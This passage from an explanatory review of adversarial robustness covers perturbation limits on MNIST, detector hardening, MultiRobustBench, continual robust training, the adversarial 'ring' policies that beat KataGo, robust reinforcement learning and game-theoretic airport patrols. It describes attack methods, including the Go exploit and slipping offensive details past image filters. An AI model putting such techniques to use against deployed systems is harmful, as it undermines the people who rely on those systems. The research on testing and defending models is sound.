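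Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. The MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and the set contains few or no images like the altered one, so a model can be far too insensitive and still get 99 per cent of the test images right.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that searched for the smallest change that would make a digit look like a different one. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. When each pixel could change by up to 40 per cent of the range from black to white, at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a new label for 88 per cent of the handmade images, but only 37 per cent of the program's.

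The researchers then tried these images on a model with a certified defence, meaning a mathematical proof of robustness. The proof guaranteed at least 87 per cent accuracy on the test set for any change within that limit. The model kept its original answer on 96 per cent of the program's 100 images, but agreed with the people on only 63 per cent. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12 per cent of the time. The proof was still correct, because it guaranteed only that the model's answers would stay the same.

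An undefended model agreed with the people on 51 per cent of the images whose label had changed under this limit, while five defended models agreed on between 8 and 27 per cent. For most of the five, no one had claimed robustness to changes that large. In a further series, models trained to resist larger changes missed changes of meaning more often.

A smaller limit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph. They then added barely visible random noise of the same L2 size to the original. Any L2 limit that allows the noise therefore also allows the pineapple. The researchers prove that constructing a distance measure that always avoids this problem is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

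Someone could exploit this by adding a small offensive detail to a picture that a filter accepts. The more strongly the filter has been trained to ignore small changes, the more likely it is to keep accepting the picture. The experiments are from 2020 and mostly concern handwritten digits, which the researchers chose because no other image set had models that withstood large changes. The percentages apply only to those models, but the conflict follows from the training formula and arises wherever S contains an image with a different correct label.

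### Hardening with attacks that would not work

Pixel changes are convenient because an altered image is still an image, whereas altered software may no longer run. Scrambling parts of a malicious file may get it past a detector, but the attack fails if the file is broken. Realistic attacks, which keep the file working, can take tens of thousands of times longer to produce than unrealistic ones. Training a system on unrealistic attacks, a form of hardening, would save a great deal of effort if it also protected against realistic ones.

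A group at the University of Luxembourg tested whether training three kinds of detector on unrealistic attacks protects them against realistic ones, and one of its members describes the results in *From Testing to Defenses*. For botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, training on unrealistic attacks that took little compute made the detector more robust to realistic ones. For text, training on swapped characters helped only a little, while training on swapped synonyms, which kept the meaning, helped far more. For malware, unrealistic attacks did not help. Generating more unrealistic attacks made no difference for botnets or malware, the two cases where the researchers tried it.

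Training a detector against an attacker who doesn't care whether a file still runs may not protect it against one who does. The first attacker has more freedom, but the model learns only from the examples the attack program produces. According to the post, training on these unrealistic attacks helped when they altered the same important features as realistic attacks and pushed them in the same direction. The botnet attacks did this, but the malware attacks never reached the detector's real weaknesses. The post suggests producing a few realistic attacks first and using them to guide the unrealistic ones, which take less work to produce.

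In each field, these results come from one model design, one hardening method and one way of describing the data. They show that a developer has to check against some realistic attacks before relying on attacks that take little compute, but they are too narrow to show that malware detectors in general gain nothing from the less demanding attacks.

### Scoring a defence against 180 attacks

By 2023, researchers were testing defences against so many sets of attacks that their results were hard to compare. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common test on CIFAR-10 with nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. These include attacks under the three pixel limits, colour changes, and two spatial attacks that move pixels.

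Raw accuracy would be unfair, because some attacks are harder to resist than others. The benchmark therefore compares a defended model h with a specialist, a model of modest size trained against that one attack P:

$$\text{score}(h,P) = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of } h \text{ under } P}{\text{accuracy of the specialist under } P}.$$

If a defence is right 30 per cent of the time under an attack where the specialist is right 60 per cent of the time, it scores 50. One ranking uses each defence's average score over all attacks, and another uses its lowest score. The stability constant measures how abruptly accuracy drops when an attack becomes slightly harder, since a model trained for an L2 limit of 0.50 should not become much less accurate at 0.51.

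The test covered sixteen published models. The best average score was 67.76 and the best worst-case score was 3.30. Random guessing among ten classes gives 10 per cent accuracy, so every model did worse than guessing under at least one attack. Spatial attacks were generally the hardest to resist.

The two rankings also had different leaders. The leader by average score classified 89 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, and the leader by worst-case score only 72 per cent. The top three worst-case scores were 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47, so it is hard to see why anybody should give up 17 points of ordinary accuracy for first place. The average is more informative, and a developer who knows how often each attack occurs can weight the attacks accordingly in its formula.

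Some common ways to improve a model did not raise its worst-case score. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because of elastic attacks. A million extra training images raised the average to 69.14 but barely changed the worst-case score. Larger networks often resist a single attack on pixel values better than smaller ones, but they generally scored lower across many attacks.

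### Several attacks at once, or one after another

Later work has improved on these figures for short lists of attacks. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, used four attacks: L2 changes, a spatial attack, L-infinity changes and recolouring. They compared training on all four from the start with training on L2 alone first and then adding the others one at a time, as a company might when researchers publish a new attack. Some versions of the training included a penalty that grows with the distance between the model's output scores for the original and attacked images.

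| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered | Average of four attacks | Worst of four for each image | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 only | 91.2% | 36.3% | 1.2% | 8.7 |
| L2 only, with penalty | 89.4% | 54.4% | 31.3% | 17.2 |
| One at a time, newest attack only | 90.4% | 42.3% | 2.5% | 16.1 |
| One at a time, repeating old attacks, with penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |
| All four from the start | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |

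The first row shows that the old problem remains. A plain L2-trained model was right 69.7 per cent of the time under L2 attack but 2.1 per cent under the spatial one. The third row shows a second problem, forgetting. A model that trains only on the newest attack loses most of what it learned about some earlier ones.

The second row is the best evidence for transfer. This model was trained on only one of the four attacks, yet its worst-case result was within about six points of that of the model trained on all four. Dai and colleagues explain this by proving that the difference in loss between two attacks cannot be much larger than the combined distance the attacks can move the model's output scores. If the penalty keeps those scores nearly unchanged under one attack, and they also change little under another, the model will do about equally well against both.

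Protection transferred less well to a longer list of attacks. In a separate test with twelve types of attack and a smaller penalty, the share of photographs that an L2-trained model classified correctly under every attack rose from 0.1 per cent to only 5.9 per cent. The method may also have the same problem as in the example of the 3 and the 5, because penalising any movement of the scores discourages a model from reacting to changes that matter as well as to those that don't. That risk is probably slight with the small limits used here.

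Even the best result leaves about 63 per cent of photographs open to at least one of four known attacks. Part of that is because the attacks are hard to defend against individually, not because the defences conflict, since a model trained only against the L-infinity attack was right only about half the time under it. On two other image sets, training against all the attacks from the start worked better than adding them one by one. *S2O* (March 2026) reported the best results yet against L1, L2 and L-infinity changes together, by combining an existing form of multi-attack training with a method that uses statistics of the model's weights. All three limit the size of pixel changes, so the results don't extend to the spatial attacks, on which the earlier models did worst.

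Adding attacks one at a time is faster than retraining from the beginning. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the last update took about three and a half hours, compared with 61 hours for full retraining. But the defender can start only once somebody has noticed the new attack, and until then the model has only the protection that carries over from training on the earlier attacks.

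## A superhuman Go program beaten by a weak player

The rules of the board game Go fix exactly what an opponent can do, whereas nobody can list every way an attacker might alter a photograph. If training against the strongest opponent protects a program against weaker ones anywhere, it should do so in Go. Two players take turns placing a stone on a 19-by-19 grid, or passing, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it.

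### Training against oneself

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download and run. Its neural network estimates how good each possible move is and who will win. Before each move, the program uses these estimates to search through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

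KataGo learned by self-play, over millions of games. After each batch of games, its training program adjusted the network's estimates to better match the results of the search and the games. KataGo's opponent improved whenever it did, so it always faced the strongest opponent available.

Game theory gives a reason to expect this to work. Let J(π, ν) be the chance that strategy π beats strategy ν when the players take each colour equally often. A minimax strategy is one that does best against its own worst opponent:

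$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu}\; J(\pi,\nu).$$

White usually gets a bonus that includes half a point, so there are no draws, and with perfect play one colour always wins. A perfect player wins every game with that colour, and so at least half of all games, whether the opponent is a champion, a beginner or someone placing stones at random. This guarantee depends on Go being a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

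Idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a minimax strategy. KataGo can only approximate one, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. It was bound to have weaknesses, but there was reason to think they would be hard to find, since self-play should already have exposed the easy ones. Some researchers had also argued that skilled play in games like Go is mostly transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A usually beats C.

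### An adversary that plays badly

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, but it couldn't see the network's weights. At first it would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

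The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

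The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program and got a different attack. The new adversary builds a small group of stones that looks lost and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In one game the researchers analysed, someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the moves to save the ring.

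This cyclic adversary, named after the ring, won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. A perfect player in KataGo's place would have won at least half of them. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware. When the researchers let KataGo search for a billion visits in five positions where it had made a losing move, it still chose a losing move in all five.

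The same adversary plays poorly against people. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where its rank settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In these games it predicted its opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo, which may have lost it some games, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much. The adversary therefore loses to amateurs even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

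Another of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, which was based on KataGo. The expert also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The trick also worked on other Go programs, including Leela Zero. These wins don't show that a beginner could do the same, because the player still had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

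An ordinary match in July 2026 gives an idea of how large nine stones are. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. But Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 18.5 points in the deciding game, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In that game Shin avoided fights and built up safe territory. The KataGo of 2026 was also a newer program that had trained on rings, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, Shin needed a head start to win by normal play, even though a less famous player could use the trick to win after giving KataGo a head start.

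### Positions that strong players avoid

This case fails the condition that a test must cover everything weaker attackers might do. A strong player can always imitate a weak one, so every move the adversary makes was available to KataGo in self-play, but training gave it no incentive to make them. Self-play replaces the minimum over all opponents ν in the formula with the current version of KataGo, which plays to win against itself. Moves that would lose to a competent opponent become rare in its games, and so do the positions they lead to. Self-play therefore approximates minimax only on positions that strong play reaches.

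In 250 games against the adversary that used the passing trick, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's network, which had trained on such positions, predicted the results almost exactly, so a neural network can learn to judge them. Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo's network failed because these positions were so different from the ones in its self-play games. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that Go programs also have trouble judging rings, which are normally very rare.

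A weaker program can even be safer. As the cyclic adversary improved against the latest version of KataGo, it got worse against a much earlier one. The researchers' Go expert thought the early version was saving its stones by accident. It seemed to make many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these protected it. Someone choosing between the two versions by their results against strong players would have picked the one more vulnerable to this attack.

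### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each, a method called adaptive attack.

KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of self-play games started from positions that contained rings, and this share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. The training worked against the original adversary, which eventually won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47 per cent of games against the same version using 4,096 visits.

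For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18 per cent of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play, which preserved its general strength.

The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses small neighbourhoods of the board and combines the results. Plausibly, the weakness arose because such a network learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that rule fails on a large ring. The researchers therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. At 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

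New adversaries beat all three. The table gives their win rates and the amount of search that the defended program used.

| Defence | New adversary's method | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
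| Nine rounds, against the final adversary of the series | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, the adversary arranges the stones so that KataGo needlessly gives two away, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network even received a list of the moves the rule forbade. The attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more.

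The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the separately trained adversary won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, where the original had won 97 per cent against the undefended program. Against the December 2023 version, the ring attack's success rate fell from 65 per cent at 4,096 visits to 27 per cent at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. But training an adversary still took less computing power than training the program it attacked. The separately trained adversary, which beat the program at 512 visits, took less than 5 per cent as much, and the final adversary of the series took 26 per cent.

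These results also complicate the explanation that KataGo lost because certain positions were missing from its training. Strong players rarely make rings, so KataGo had never learned about them, but it still failed after its developer added them to its training. The new adversaries used rings of other sizes or put different stones inside them. A person who understands one such position can handle the others about equally well, but the defended programs treated them almost as separate problems. Adding the missing positions may therefore not be enough if the network learns each variant separately. Tseng and colleagues found the weakness in a transformer too, so they think self-play is a likely cause, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would avoid it.

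Defending against any single known attack took little computing power. In the nine rounds, training the adversary to find attacks took 18 times as much as training the defender. The researchers suggest looking for faster ways to train many different adversaries, and replacing pure self-play with training against a population of strategies. A program could also keep learning after release, so that it changes while an attacker is still studying it.

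### Later work on Go programs

A network that combines the two designs has done better on rings. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers and trained the network on games between strong human players. They then played it against the original cyclic adversary in 720 games that began with a ring already on the board. It lost 23.9 per cent of them, while a purely convolutional network of the same depth lost 70.4 per cent. The improvement is large, but it was measured against an old adversary. KataGo's first defence also did well against the original adversary, then failed when researchers retrained the attacker.

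*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method meant to find weaknesses more quickly. It searches for situations that a game-playing program handles badly, and it doesn't need to train an adversary first. This could reduce the computation that limited the nine-round defence, though finding a bad position is easier than finding a way to steer an opponent into it.

KataGo has kept improving. By July 2026, volunteers had contributed more than 95 million training games, according to KataGo's training site, and stronger networks had come out in March and April. That summer its developers released a transformer-based design, which misreads complicated fights less often, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. But these are gains in ordinary play, and KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the cyclic adversary first beat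 it. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost to cyclic attacks, so the new design needs testing against a newly trained adversary before anyone can assume it is safe.

### The price of preparing for the worst

Even a true minimax strategy would only guarantee a minimum result against every opponent, which may be far below the best possible result against a weak one. In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time, and nobody can beat it on average. But it only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, when playing paper would win every time.

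*Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) covers this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The programs control simulated walking or running robots, and an attacker slightly falsifies the robots' sensor readings. Developers usually train a single policy, or rule for choosing actions, to do as well as possible under the worst attack. Liu and colleagues argue that most real attacks will be milder, because an attacker may have trouble reaching the sensors and the most damaging attack is hard to compute.

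They keep several policies instead of one. Suppose that four policies earn these rewards:

| Policy | Mild attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 |
| B | 90 | 38 |
| C | 60 | 35 |
| D | 68 | 38.5 |

Worst-case training chooses A, which scores two points more than B under the strong attack but 40 fewer under the mild one. C is never worth using, because B beats it in both columns. D is also unnecessary, because choosing between A and B by coin toss scores 70 and 39 on average, which beats D in both columns. Liu and colleagues call policies like C and D dominated. A and B are non-dominated, so the program should keep both.

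A real robot has far too many possible policies to list, so the method builds its set one policy at a time. If it already has policies π₁ to πₖ, it looks for

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\omega}\; \max_{\nu}\; \Big( J(\pi,\nu) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'\sim\omega}\big[J(\pi',\nu)\big] \Big).$$

Here J is the reward that a policy earns under attack ν, and ω is a way of mixing the policies already in the set. The formula measures a candidate's advantage over the mixture that leaves it the least advantage, under the attack where the candidate helps most. The method adds the candidate with the largest advantage and stops when no candidate's advantage exceeds a small chosen threshold. In practice, the researchers solve a simpler version of this problem.

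Once deployed, the program isn't told which attack it faces. It starts by giving each policy an equal chance of being picked, picks one at random for each run, and then raises the chances of those that earn high rewards. The gap between its average reward and that of the best policy in the set shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of runs.

The researchers compared a set of five policies with several programs trained for the worst case. The table shows average rewards over 50 runs, first for WocaR, which earlier work had found the most robust in most of these simulations, and then for the new method.

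| Simulated robot | No attack | Random disturbance | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 → 3,652 | 3,633 → 3,653 | 2,579 → 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 → 6,319 | 4,244 → 6,309 | 2,722 → 5,803 |
| Halfcheetah | 6,032 → 7,095 | 5,969 → 6,297 | 4,269 → 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 → 5,769 | 5,558 → 5,630 | 3,164 → 4,312 |

The new method did better in every cell, although WocaR did better on Halfcheetah under another attack, of intermediate strength. The gains under random disturbance were about 49 per cent for Walker2d but less than 6 per cent for each of the other three robots, so in most of these simulations worst-case training reduced performance only slightly under mild attack. For three of the four robots, the largest percentage gain came under the strongest attack. The new method could not have made such gains over policies that already had the best possible worst-case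 performance. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from finding better policies in general, rather than from trading a little worst-case protection for better results elsewhere.

The method also did better when the strongest attack switched on and off, and three policies were enough to beat the older programs under that attack. Training took about twice as long. Liu and colleagues prove that some problems need an enormous set of policies. In one problem with only two states and two actions, the number needed to come close to the best result doubles with each extra step. In their tests on fixed attacks, the program also needed up to 800 runs to settle on the best policy, which is too slow against an attacker who strikes once.

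## Airport patrols planned for a rational attacker

The airport terminal an attacker would most like to hit may not be the one whose loss would hurt the public most, so an attacker who makes a poor choice for itself can do more harm than one who chooses well. This can't happen in Go, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the opponent who plays best for itself also does the most damage.

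### Committing to a random patrol

The police at Los Angeles International Airport can't guard all eight terminals at once. If they patrolled on a fixed timetable, anyone who watched long enough would learn when each terminal was unguarded. So since August 2007, a program called ARMOR has drawn up random schedules for them, using probabilities calculated from game theory. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) describes the model behind it, which the US Federal Air Marshals Service has also used since October 2009.

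The model is a Stackelberg security game. The defender moves first by committing to a probability of guarding each target. The attacker watches until these probabilities are clear, though not where the guards will be on a given day, and then attacks one target. If the defender guards target i with probability xᵢ, the attacker's expected payoff there is

$$U_i^a = x_i P_i^a + (1-x_i) R_i^a,$$

where R is the attacker's reward for hitting an unguarded target and P is the penalty for running into a guard. The defender has a similar formula with different payoffs. Extra guards at a target always help the defender and hurt the attacker, but not necessarily by the same amount.

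ARMOR assumes that the attacker picks the target with the highest expected payoff, and chooses the probabilities that give the defender the best result against that attacker. Its algorithm can also handle several types of attacker with different goals, weighted by how likely each type is, but assumes that every type chooses perfectly.

### Two targets and one guard

Suppose one guard protects two targets, standing at A with probability c and at B the rest of the time. An attack on a guarded target fails, and neither side loses anything. If A is attacked while unguarded, the attacker gains 4 and the defender loses 2. If B is attacked while unguarded, the attacker gains only 1 but the defender loses 10.

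| | Attacker's expected gain | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on A | 4(1 − c) | 2(1 − c) |
| Attack on B | c | 10c |

A rational attacker prefers A when 4(1 − c) is larger than c, which means when c is below 0.8. In that range, the defender loses less by guarding A more. Above 0.8, the attacker switches to B and the expected loss jumps to more than 8. The best plan against this attacker is c = 0.8, with an expected loss of 0.4. At exactly 0.8, the two targets are worth the same to the attacker. Theorists usually assume that the attacker then picks A, which is better for the defender, because the defender can make A the more attractive target by guarding it very slightly less.

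Now suppose someone wants to attack B for reasons of their own, such as a grudge against a company based there. B is unguarded 80 per cent of the time, so the expected loss is 8, twenty times what the defender planned for. This attacker doesn't have to watch the patrols or calculate anything.

The minimax plan makes the two expected losses equal. Solving 2(1 − c) = 10c gives c = 1/6, so the expected loss is about 1.67 whichever target the attacker chooses.

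If a share q of attackers want B and the rest are rational, the expected loss for any c up to 0.8 is

$$(1-q)\cdot 2(1-c) + q\cdot 10c \;=\; 2(1-q) + (12q-2)\,c.$$

When q is below 1/6, the loss falls as c rises, so the best plan is still c = 0.8. Above 1/6, the loss rises with c, so the best plan is c = 0, with the guard always at B. The first plan loses 1.16 on average if 10 per cent of attackers want B, and the second loses 1.4 on average if 30 per cent do. Both losses are smaller than the minimax plan's 1.67, but the minimax plan loses the same amount for every q, which is useful to a defender who has no idea what q is.

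The rational attacker is the strongest in the usual sense because no other attacker gains more from an attack. But the subsumption claim depends on the defender's loss, and the attacker who settles for a small gain at B causes the largest loss. Planning against the rational attacker puts no useful limit on that damage. Subsumption holds for the minimax plan because it limits the defender's maximum loss across every target an attacker might choose.

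### When a small mistake does great harm

An attacker with ordinary motives can also cause this problem by misjudging the odds. If the defender sets c at 0.79, A is worth 0.84 to the attacker and B is worth 0.79. An attacker who mistakenly picks B gives up only 0.05, but the defender loses 7.9 instead of 0.42.

Near-ties like this are common in rational plans because the defender keeps moving guards to the most attractive target until another becomes equally attractive. *Beyond Best Response* (2026), which applies these games to deceiving intruders in computer networks, reports that errors in predicting the attacker matter mainly when they change which of the tied targets the attacker picks. A plan that allowed for imperfect choices moved resources only slightly but performed much better when the prediction was wrong. The absolute gains were modest, and both networks in the study were based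 on the same eight software flaws.

### Experiments with human attackers

To find out how people choose, Pita and colleagues had 218 people play 2,960 games. Each player tried to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors, which stood for the eight terminals, while three pirates kept guard. Players won 1 to 10 points for a theft and lost 1 to 10 for choosing a guarded door. Most of the players were engineering students, who started with $8 and won or lost 15 cents per point. Depending on the game, players saw no earlier patrols, 5 patrols, 20 patrols or the exact probability of a guard at each door.

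The researchers compared the rational plan with COBRA, a method that allows for two human weaknesses. COBRA assumes that the attacker may choose any target whose value is within ε of the best, and it plans for whichever of these would hurt the defender most. It also assumes that people who know little about a set of probabilities start by treating them as equal and are slow to change their minds. A weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the attacker holds on to the belief that the probabilities are equal.

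The rational plan did worst in the first of four sets of payoffs, designed so that a wrong choice by the attacker could lose the defender many points. It should have earned the defender 0.39 points per game. Against players who knew the exact probabilities, it lost 2.19, and only 12.5 per cent of them chose the predicted door. One version of COBRA lost 0.33. Even the minimax plan would have done better than the rational plan, because it limited the expected loss to 1.63 at any door.

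That version of COBRA used a value of α meant for players who had seen only five patrols, and the researchers had expected it to do badly against fully informed ones, but it did well. In follow-up games, intermediate values of α worked best for three of the four sets of payoffs. The researchers suggest that part of the reason, which COBRA's designers hadn't foreseen, is that people find it hard to reason about guards spread almost evenly over many doors, so their choices become less predictable.

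With the third set of payoffs, however, the rational plan did significantly better than every other plan against fully informed players, although a retuned COBRA later lost slightly less, 1.35 points compared with 1.5. The fourth set was zero-sum, as Go is. In a zero-sum game, the rational plan and the minimax plan are the same, and any mistake by the attacker helps the defender.

When players had seen no patrols, COBRA could also exploit their ignorance by concentrating guards at the few doors it predicted they would choose. With one set of payoffs, this turned an average loss of 1.46 into a gain of 0.7. But players who knew how likely each door was to be guarded could easily avoid those few doors, so the same plan did poorly against them.

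### From a sharp cutoff to gradual mistakes

COBRA treats a target just inside its margin as a serious risk and largely ignores one just outside it. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2011), in *Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games*, replaced this cutoff with quantal response, an older model in which people usually choose good options but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of an attack on target i is

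$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i^a}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k^a}}.$$

When λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the choices approach perfect rationality. The researchers estimated λ at 0.76 from the COBRA experiments. At that value, attackers choose a target worth one point more than another about 2.1 times as often.

The first test of the method used 40 people and seven sets of payoffs. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, repeated it with at least 80 online workers in each game. The quantal plan did significantly better than the minimax plan with all seven sets of payoffs, better than the rational plan with six and better than COBRA with five. On average, 67 per cent of players did not attack the target that the rational model predicted.

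One of these games closely resembled the two-target example. COBRA left one gate almost unguarded because an attack there was worth only 1 point to the player, while the best gate was worth about 3.2 on average. The defender lost 6 points if an attack on the nearly unguarded gate succeeded. About 14 per cent of players chose that gate anyway, perhaps because they preferred a nearly certain point to a gamble.

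The quantal plan had a similar weakness. In two more games, it gave little protection to a gate where a successful attack would do serious damage, and more than 10 per cent of players attacked that gate. Yang and colleagues then changed the model to assume that people are especially drawn to the least guarded target. The new plan put more guards at the gate, and none of the 80 players attacked it.

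### Limiting the damage without predicting the attacker

Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, tried to avoid modelling people's choices at all. Their method, MATCH, ties the defender's loss to the attacker's. If an attacker gives up some amount by choosing target j instead of the best target, the defender's result can be worse than planned by at most β times that amount:

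$$U^d_{\text{planned}} - U^d_j \;\le\; \beta\,\big(U^a_{\text{best}} - U^a_j\big).$$

With β = 0, the attacker cannot make the result worse than planned, so the defender gets the minimax guarantee. The limit has no effect when β is very large, and the plan is then the same as for a rational attacker. The researchers used β = 1 throughout.

The table shows all five methods applied to the two-target example, using the experiments' values of ε = 2.5, λ = 0.76 and β = 1. COBRA's α is 0 because the attacker knows the probabilities. The experiments used larger payoffs, so the numbers only illustrate how the plans differ.

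| Plan | Probability of guarding A | Loss if the attack is on A | Loss if the attack is on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational attacker | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8.00 |
| MATCH | 0.35 | 1.29 | 3.53 |
| COBRA | 0.30 | 1.40 | 3.00 |
| Quantal response | 0.28 | 1.44 | 2.80 |
| Minimax | 0.17 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with quantal response on 104 sets of payoffs, far more than earlier studies used. The 363 participants played 8,823 games. MATCH did significantly better in 42 of the 100 new sets and quantal response in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce about five significant differences in 100 tests, so luck could explain quantal response's six wins but not MATCH's 42. The researchers chose the 100 sets to cover a wide range of differences between the two plans, so 42 per cent is not an estimate of how often MATCH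 would win in practice.

The quantal model's predictions failed a statistical test of fit in 83 of the 100 games. To check whether a poor choice of λ caused this, the researchers estimated it again for 15 of the games that MATCH had won, and got values from 0.01 to 1.39. Against 41 new players, MATCH was still significantly better in eight of the 15 games, and neither method was better in the other seven. MATCH was likely to win fewer games this time because the researchers had picked only games it had already won. Even so, a defender who can't run trials on real attackers would have trouble choosing λ, and a value that suits one airport might not suit another.

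### The case for the rational model

Yang and colleagues (2011) call the rational attacker "a reasonable proxy for the worst case of a highly intelligent attacker". Their later paper describes the assumption as a sensible starting point for the first systems in use. Planners can apply it without data on how attackers behave, and such data are scarce. Planning for a rational attacker is also safe against an attacker's mistakes when the game is zero-sum, and nearly safe when the attacker's gains and the defender's losses rise and fall together.

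*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, in a class of games that includes ARMOR, the best plan against an attacker who has watched the patrols is also an equilibrium plan against one who has not. The defender therefore doesn't need to know which kind of attacker is coming. In the two-target example, c = 0.8 is right in both cases, but the expected loss rises from 0.4 to 1.67 if the attacker has not seen the patrols, because in equilibrium that attacker chooses B one time in six.

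The experiments may also make attackers look less rational than they are. The online workers in Yang and colleagues' larger study played 40 games, spending an average of 42 seconds on each, and each point was worth one cent. Someone who plans an attack for months might choose much more carefully. The researchers acknowledge that real attackers differ from the players and see their choices differently, but argue that the weaknesses in their models appear in many other studies of how people decide.

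The experiments provide less evidence about attackers with unusual aims. All the players earned money for points, so a bad choice usually came from a mistake or a dislike of risk. In the MATCH study, the researchers also discarded the results of anyone who missed the obviously best gate in two test games. This removed people who were clicking at random, but it would also have removed anyone who wanted a different gate for reasons of their own.

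Allowing for mistakes gives some protection against such people. If someone is set on attacking B in the two-target example, the defender loses between 2.8 and 3.5 under the three intermediate plans, instead of 8. That is still around twice the minimax loss, because these plans assume that few attackers will accept a much smaller gain. ARMOR's algorithm could include people who want to attack B as a separate type, but someone would first have to think of them and estimate how many there are.

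### Training a classifier against a range of aims

The same choice arises in training image classifiers. Adversarial training prepares a model for an attacker who benefits from any error. In *Adversaries with Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) argue that this is often too pessimistic, because most attackers want particular errors. An online seller might want a product to look more expensive, but has no reason to make it look cheaper.

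They describe an aim by a function u(y, ŷ), which is 1 if the attacker benefits when the model labels an image of class y as ŷ, and 0 otherwise. The trainer chooses a set U of plausible aims and looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{u\in U}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_u),\,y\big)\big], \qquad \delta_u = \arg\max_{\delta\in S}\; u\big(y,\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

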